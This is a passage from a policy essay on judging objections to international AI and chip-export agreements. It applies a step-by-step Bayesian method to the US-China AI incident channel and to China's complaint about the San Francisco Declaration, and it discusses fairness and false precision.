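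The critics focused less on whether the controls would stop the spyware trade. Italy, a member, gave Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and did not withdraw it until 2016. This was a failure by a member, and it had little to do with the researchers' objection or the amendment made in response.

### The American chip rule of January 2025

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office. The rule was American export law, not an international agreement, but it would have governed most of the world's access to advanced AI chips. It divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and others under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. About 120 countries in between, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the Gulf states, faced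 a default limit of roughly 50,000 advanced chips each for 2025 to 2027. They could get more through agreements with Washington or through specially approved companies.

Nvidia attacked the US AI diffusion rule before its publication, saying the restrictions would damage American competitiveness without improving security. It also praised the AI policy of Donald Trump's first term, a week before his second began. Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, predicted that the rule would give most of the world market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February that countries in the rule's middle group would look elsewhere for their AI. All three companies expected to sell chips or computing power to those countries. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, supported the rule and asked for tighter limits in some places, so both sides had commercial interests.

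Governments in the middle group mostly complained of unfairness and asked for better access, rather than making predictions. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in this group, and the European Commission replied that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Polish ministers objected that Poland was treated differently from Germany.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The companies had said much the same, but a new government's reasons for dropping its predecessor's policy are weak evidence that the policy would have failed. Trump was in the Gulf that week announcing large sales of AI chips, some of which the rule would have made difficult.

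The rule was dropped before any country reached its limit, so its withdrawal is almost no evidence of whether buyers would have turned to China. Other evidence makes that doubtful, at least for the first few years. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would probably sell most or all of them in China. Even if Huawei had exported them all and each had matched Nvidia's, they would have filled the default limits of only four of the 120 countries. Glueck's prediction is more plausible over ten years, because the limits might have encouraged Chinese companies to expand and customers to wait for their chips.

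The forecast of diplomatic resentment was the easiest to make, and it came true at once, because the European and Polish complaints expressed that resentment.

### Which kinds of claim have held up

Outsiders in these cases made three kinds of claim, which differ in how much the objector knows that others don't. Objectors have an advantage on technical side effects. A researcher who reports software flaws every week knows what such a report contains, and the diplomats who drafted the intrusion controls apparently did not. False claims about a text are also easy to expose, which discourages bluffing. But one successful case can't show how often such objections are right, and this one is famous partly because the objectors won.

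Companies also know more than anyone else about what a rule will cost them, but outsiders can't easily check what they say. Their warnings are still a sign that a rule will cost something. In 2023 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, warned that American controls on chip sales to China could do enormous damage to American technology companies. The US government tightened the controls that October. Nvidia did lose Chinese sales, but its data-centre revenue more than doubled in the following financial year, from about $47 billion to about $115 billion, because demand elsewhere grew so quickly. It might have earned even more without the controls, but that is a much smaller claim than Huang's.

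Forecasts about whether a rule will survive politically reflect the objector's power as much as the rule itself. Nvidia, Oracle and Microsoft helped bring down the 2025 rule, but so did an election that had little to do with chips. Nvidia's opposition did not stop the 2023 tightening. The 2025 victory also did not settle the matter for the states in the middle group, because the American chip rule of November 2026 again requires licences for sales to companies in several of them.

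Objectors often join the three kinds of claim into one argument: a clause covers too much, so complying will be very expensive, so the rule will collapse. Google was right about the first step, that the intrusion controls covered ordinary security work. Its estimate of tens of thousands of licences may also have been right, but the governments changed the text before the estimate could be tested.

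## How should a particular objection be weighed?

A single objection often joins a claim that anyone can check to one that nobody can, so a listener has to take it apart before giving it a probability. These steps work best in order:

1. Split the statement into separate claims. Set aside complaints of unfairness and bids for a seat, which may deserve an answer but are not forecasts.
2. Name the kind of failure each remaining claim predicts: breakdown among the parties, defeat from outside, or inadequacy. Describe an event that would show by a certain date whether it had happened.
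3. Set a prior for that event from comparable agreements.
4. Ask whether this actor would have objected anyway. If so, the mere fact that it objected has a likelihood ratio close to 1.
5. Check every claim that doesn't depend on trusting the speaker, and give what you find its own likelihood ratio.
6. Look for costly acts that match the words, such as investment or a new law, and for chances to act that the objector passed up.
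7. Ask whether the objector could cause the failure and, if so, how likely it is to try.
8. Count objectors who share a motive or a source as one.
9. Write the result as a probability with a date and a test, so that somebody else can score it.

The prior comes early because a forecaster who has just heard a persuasive argument will tend to remember the agreements that support it.

The probabilities in the two examples that follow are illustrative.

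### The missing definition of an AI incident

The Tribune notes that nobody has defined an AI incident and predicts that officials therefore won't use the US-China incident channel when they should. That would make the channel inadequate without necessarily ending it, since both governments could keep it open and never use it. The Tribune also fears rules made by two powers and wants a role for India, but a forecaster can set these points aside because neither is a prediction that the channel will fail.

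A test could apply if an AI system from one country breaks into a network in the other and the break-in becomes public. The channel fails if neither government has said by 31 December 2027 that it used the channel to report the break-in. If no such break-in becomes public, the test gives no result. The test needs a definition of an incident, and one sentence was enough to provide it, but getting two governments to sign that sentence would be much harder.

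Crisis lines are the best comparisons for setting the prior. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding between rivals, and notes that they have no enforcement or verification. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) says that people often cite as a model the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. The two countries still run them around the clock.

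Washington and Moscow used their crisis lines fairly well, but Washington and Beijing have a worse record. In April 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts for hours. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary. But General Mark Milley reached his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that no American attack was coming. With so few cases, 60 per cent is a reasonable prior for failure, though someone who gave more weight to the Soviet record might start at 30 per cent.

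The factual claim is correct. The two governments' announcements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, don't define an incident. They also use different names for the technology, with the American text referring to "SI incidents" and the Chinese text to "AI incidents". On 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. The Shenzhen meeting two days later seems to have changed little. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a notification mechanism, but that its scope and operation remained unclear.

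The argument that there will be no call without a definition is weaker. The Tribune's own example, the 1963 hotline, had no detailed definition either. Washington and Moscow had agreed only that the line was for use "in time of emergency", yet they still used it. They first relied on it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Washington used it to explain why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship. The call in 2023 also failed for a reason other than a missing definition. China's defence ministry blamed the atmosphere the United States had created.

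A government may also want to call even without a definition. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by Christopher LaRoche, who worries that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. That danger gives the government whose agents are responsible a strong reason to call. The definition matters more in less obvious cases. Stephen Wu, an investor whom The Straits Times also quotes, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count.

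Another objection to the channel is more plausibly decisive. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that AI companies in the two countries don't currently provide the information the channel would need. Even with a perfect definition, an official can't report an incident that no company has told the government about. No American federal law specifically requires companies to report safety incidents to the government, and neither does the White House Accord. The Chinese government has more authority over its companies but divides their supervision among several agencies.

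It is hard to say whether The Tribune's writer would have objected anyway, but Indian interests don't seem to dictate the objection. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, wrote about the same summit in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* (The Indian Express) and called incident notification the most feasible kind of cooperation. He treated agreement on what counts as a reportable incident as a separate task, so he apparently thinks notification calls could start before that task is done. LaRoche, Wu and The Tribune all mention the same gap, and a forecaster should count it once. India doesn't appear to have made any sacrifice that would reveal its expectations, and it couldn't prevent a call between Washington and Beijing.

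The remaining evidence is the lack of published detailed thresholds. New channels rarely publish these within two months, so suppose the probability of finding none by now is 0.95 if the channel will fail the test and 0.85 if it will pass. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.12, which raises the estimated probability of failure from 60 to about 63 per cent.

The same gap would mean much more a year after the September summit. The table shows how a forecaster might revise a current estimate of 63 per cent based on what the governments have published by then.

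| By 30 September 2027 | Probability if the channel will fail | Probability if it will be used | New estimate of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 0.80 | 0.40 | 77% |
| A shared definition only | 0.15 | 0.30 | 46% |
| A shared definition, and both countries require companies to report | 0.05 | 0.30 | 22% |

### China's complaint about exclusive groupings

In its objection to the San Francisco Declaration, the Chinese Foreign Ministry claims only that the group shuts China out and that this is wrong, and makes no prediction.

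The claim that the group shuts China out is broadly true. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes Pax Silica, the initiative from which the declaration grew, as an attempt to build a coalition that can compete with China. American officials deny that they want to isolate anyone, and IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China* quotes their description of a "positive-sum partnership". But even if Beijing's account is entirely true, it doesn't show whether the declaration will work, because excluding a rival is part of the method if the purpose is to keep sensitive technology out of rivals' hands.

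The ministry made no prediction, so a forecaster has to add one. It could be that the declaration will fail through inadequacy, meaning that its signatories will not have put into effect any joint measure against the theft or smuggling of AI technology by 31 December 2027. A fair prior for that failure is 50 per cent, because the declaration is non-binding and only about half of the international economic organisations in Julia Gray's study were really functioning. This prior is rough, because many of those organisations had treaties and permanent staff, which the declaration lacks.

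Beijing would almost certainly have objected anyway, since it had used nearly the same words in July, before the declaration existed. If the probability of this complaint was 0.97 whether the declaration will fail or succeed, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate of failure stays at 50 per cent. The ratio might even be slightly below 1, because China would lose more from a group that worked. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. Statements by other Chinese ministries and official newspapers add almost no further evidence.

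China's recent conduct is more informative than its complaint. On 17 November its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American chip rule. At the time, a pause in some of China's controls on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States was about to expire. Manufacturers need these materials for chips and military equipment. Beijing could have retaliated by letting the pause expire, without announcing anything new, as The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* explains. Instead, it extended the pause on 24 November. Fraza's *Китай зробив новий крок у торговельному протистоянні зі США* gives the new end date as 27 January 2027.

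The extension concerns the trade truce with Washington, not the declaration, and China has other reasons for patience, including a leadership congress in 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said action was still possible. But China passed up a countermeasure it had ready, so it is probably a little less likely to use its minerals against the group soon.

China could do the group real harm. Suppose the declaration has a 46 per cent chance of failing if China keeps supplying these minerals and a 60 per cent chance if it cuts them off before the end of 2027. With a 30 per cent chance of a cut-off, the overall estimate is 50 per cent. If the extension reduces the chance of a cut-off to 20 per cent, the estimate falls only slightly, to 49 per cent, but the complaint did not change it at all. If China lets the pause expire in January and stops the supply, the estimate should rise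 to 60 per cent. However, a cut-off might instead make failure less likely by frightening the signatories into working together faster.

So the result at the end of November 2026 is about 50 per cent, the same as before anyone in Beijing spoke.

### The parties' assurances

The governments that make an agreement want people to believe in it, so their expressions of confidence should be weighed in the same way as objections. Suppose the probability that officials would praise the incident channel is 98 per cent if it will work and 95 per cent if it will fail. Their praise then lowers the estimated probability of failure only from 60 per cent to 59 per cent.

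In Shenzhen, Donald Trump told Xi Jinping that "we are never going to have a problem" as long as the two of them were in charge. His assurance is very weak evidence that there will be no problems, but the condition he attached points to a weakness, because his term ends in January 2029. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made a similar point to The Straits Times, saying the test of the summits would be whether they produced working arrangements that reduced the need for presidents to step into every dispute.

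A party's admissions are better evidence than its praise. *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 10 November, more than six weeks after the White House had announced the U.S.-China incident channel, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing it as a plan. He had every reason to present the channel as finished, so it very probably wasn't finished when he spoke.

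Silence from the other party to an agreement can also affect how much weight an objection deserves. No written statement from the Shenzhen talks confirms Bessent's account of an understanding on military AI, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In 2024, by contrast, the United States and China agreed on public wording about human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

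Suppose a forecaster starts with a 40 per cent probability that the two presidents did not settle what Bessent described. The forecaster puts the probability of a written confirmation within a week at 0.5 if they did settle it and 0.05 if they didn't. If the week passes without one, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, which raises the 40 per cent estimate to 56 per cent. The forecaster should lower the estimate again if Beijing publishes the wording later.

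The parties' spending is also evidence of how serious they are. The United States could pay for people who can recognise an incident, which would show that it expects to use the incident channel. Lee and Hedlin report that the main federal body for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has nearly $90 million. Pax Silica does better by this measure. The Atlantic Council reports that at least three members have committed money through their sovereign wealth funds. Some of that money, however, might have gone into the same projects for profit alone.

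The parties can also help make their optimism come true, just as an outsider may be able to cause the failure it predicts. If each government believes the other will answer its calls, it has more reason to keep its own desk staffed. So a forecaster can't entirely dismiss an assurance from someone who controls part of the outcome. But a commitment to staff the desk would be better evidence than a speech about trust.

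### Does this let the powerful ignore everyone else?

Powerful states could abuse this procedure by excluding a country from an agreement, which gives it a reason to want the agreement to fail, and then citing that motive to dismiss its objections. Gill-Tiney (2026) argues in *The Age of Strategic Exclusion* that major powers are increasingly trying to shut out their rivals, so more governments could have their objections dismissed this way.

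A speaker's interests are a reason to discount only what rests on the speaker's word. India's interests therefore did not weaken The Tribune's point about the missing definition. A speaker's interests also don't weaken a complaint of unfairness, because such a complaint isn't a forecast. China's complaint did not change the estimate of whether the agreement would fail, but the signatories may still owe China an answer.

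An official who discounts an objection should be able to name something the same government could have said or done that would have changed the estimate. In China's case, letting the minerals pause expire would have changed it. An official who can't think of anything has decided not to listen and is using the discount as an excuse.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it *testimonial injustice* when prejudice makes a listener believe someone less than they deserve. Discounting an objection because the speaker stands to gain is different in principle, since it doesn't depend on who the speaker is. In practice a listener can easily slip from one to the other, for example by treating every African government's doubts as a bid for cheaper chips while treating a Dutch minister's as expertise.

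Treating expensive acts as evidence that a government believes its own objection favors rich states, which can afford more of them. A government that can't buy a $10 billion reserve of chips may be just as sure that an agreement will fail as one that can. It is fairer to compare the resources an act takes with what the government has. By that measure, a small state that moves scarce engineers onto a backup plan gives strong evidence that it believes its objection. If a state lacked the resources for any such act, its failure to act is no evidence of what it believes.

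The challenge can't be answered completely, because the parties hold most of the evidence. If Washington fails to tell Beijing about an AI accident, Kenya has no way of finding out. It can only say that it doubts the channel is working, and the procedure gives the least weight to unsupported statements like that. The parties could fix this by publishing basic records, such as how many notices they had exchanged. Until they do, the low weight given to Kenya's doubts partly reflects the parties' secrecy, so it shouldn't be treated as evidence that they have kept the agreement.

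### Are the numbers false precision?

The probabilities in these examples are based on assumptions, not measurements. A figure such as 63 per cent looks as if it came from data, and people may trust it far too much once they repeat it without its assumptions.

An essay summarised in HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* makes this objection using the 2011 decision to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be hiding. Barack Obama's advisers looked at much the same intelligence and reached different estimates. In the essay's hypothetical example, an AI system combines them into a probability of 63.7 per cent. That figure would be more precise than any adviser's estimate, but it would not show which evidence each adviser had believed.

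Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the guesswork, though. A minister who says that the incident channel will "probably" fail has also made an estimate, but nobody can tell whether it was 55 or 90 per cent. With numbers, a critic can at least see which assumption to dispute.

A forecaster can also try a range of assumptions to see which of them matter. If the prior for the incident channel lies anywhere from 30 to 75 per cent, and the likelihood ratio for the missing definition anywhere from 1 to 1.3, the final estimate runs from 30 to about 80 per cent, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast. But whatever the prior, the missing definition adds no more than about seven percentage points. So whether or not 63 was the right figure, the record of US-China crisis calls is a better basis for arguing that the channel will fail than the missing definition is.

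The published result should be rounded to "about 60 per cent", because the evidence on the channel does not support a more precise figure. Rounding removes the three percentage points that the objection added, which fairly reflects how little weight it deserves today.

Rounding probabilities too coarsely can make forecasts less accurate. In 2018 Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues found this when they replaced the numbers in nearly 900,000 geopolitical forecasts with broad verbal categories. But those forecasters answered many questions and learned their scores. Someone who gives a 60 per cent chance to each of fifty events can check whether about thirty happen. There are only a handful of AI agreements, most less than a year old, so it will be many years before anyone can show that their probabilities for such agreements are reliable.
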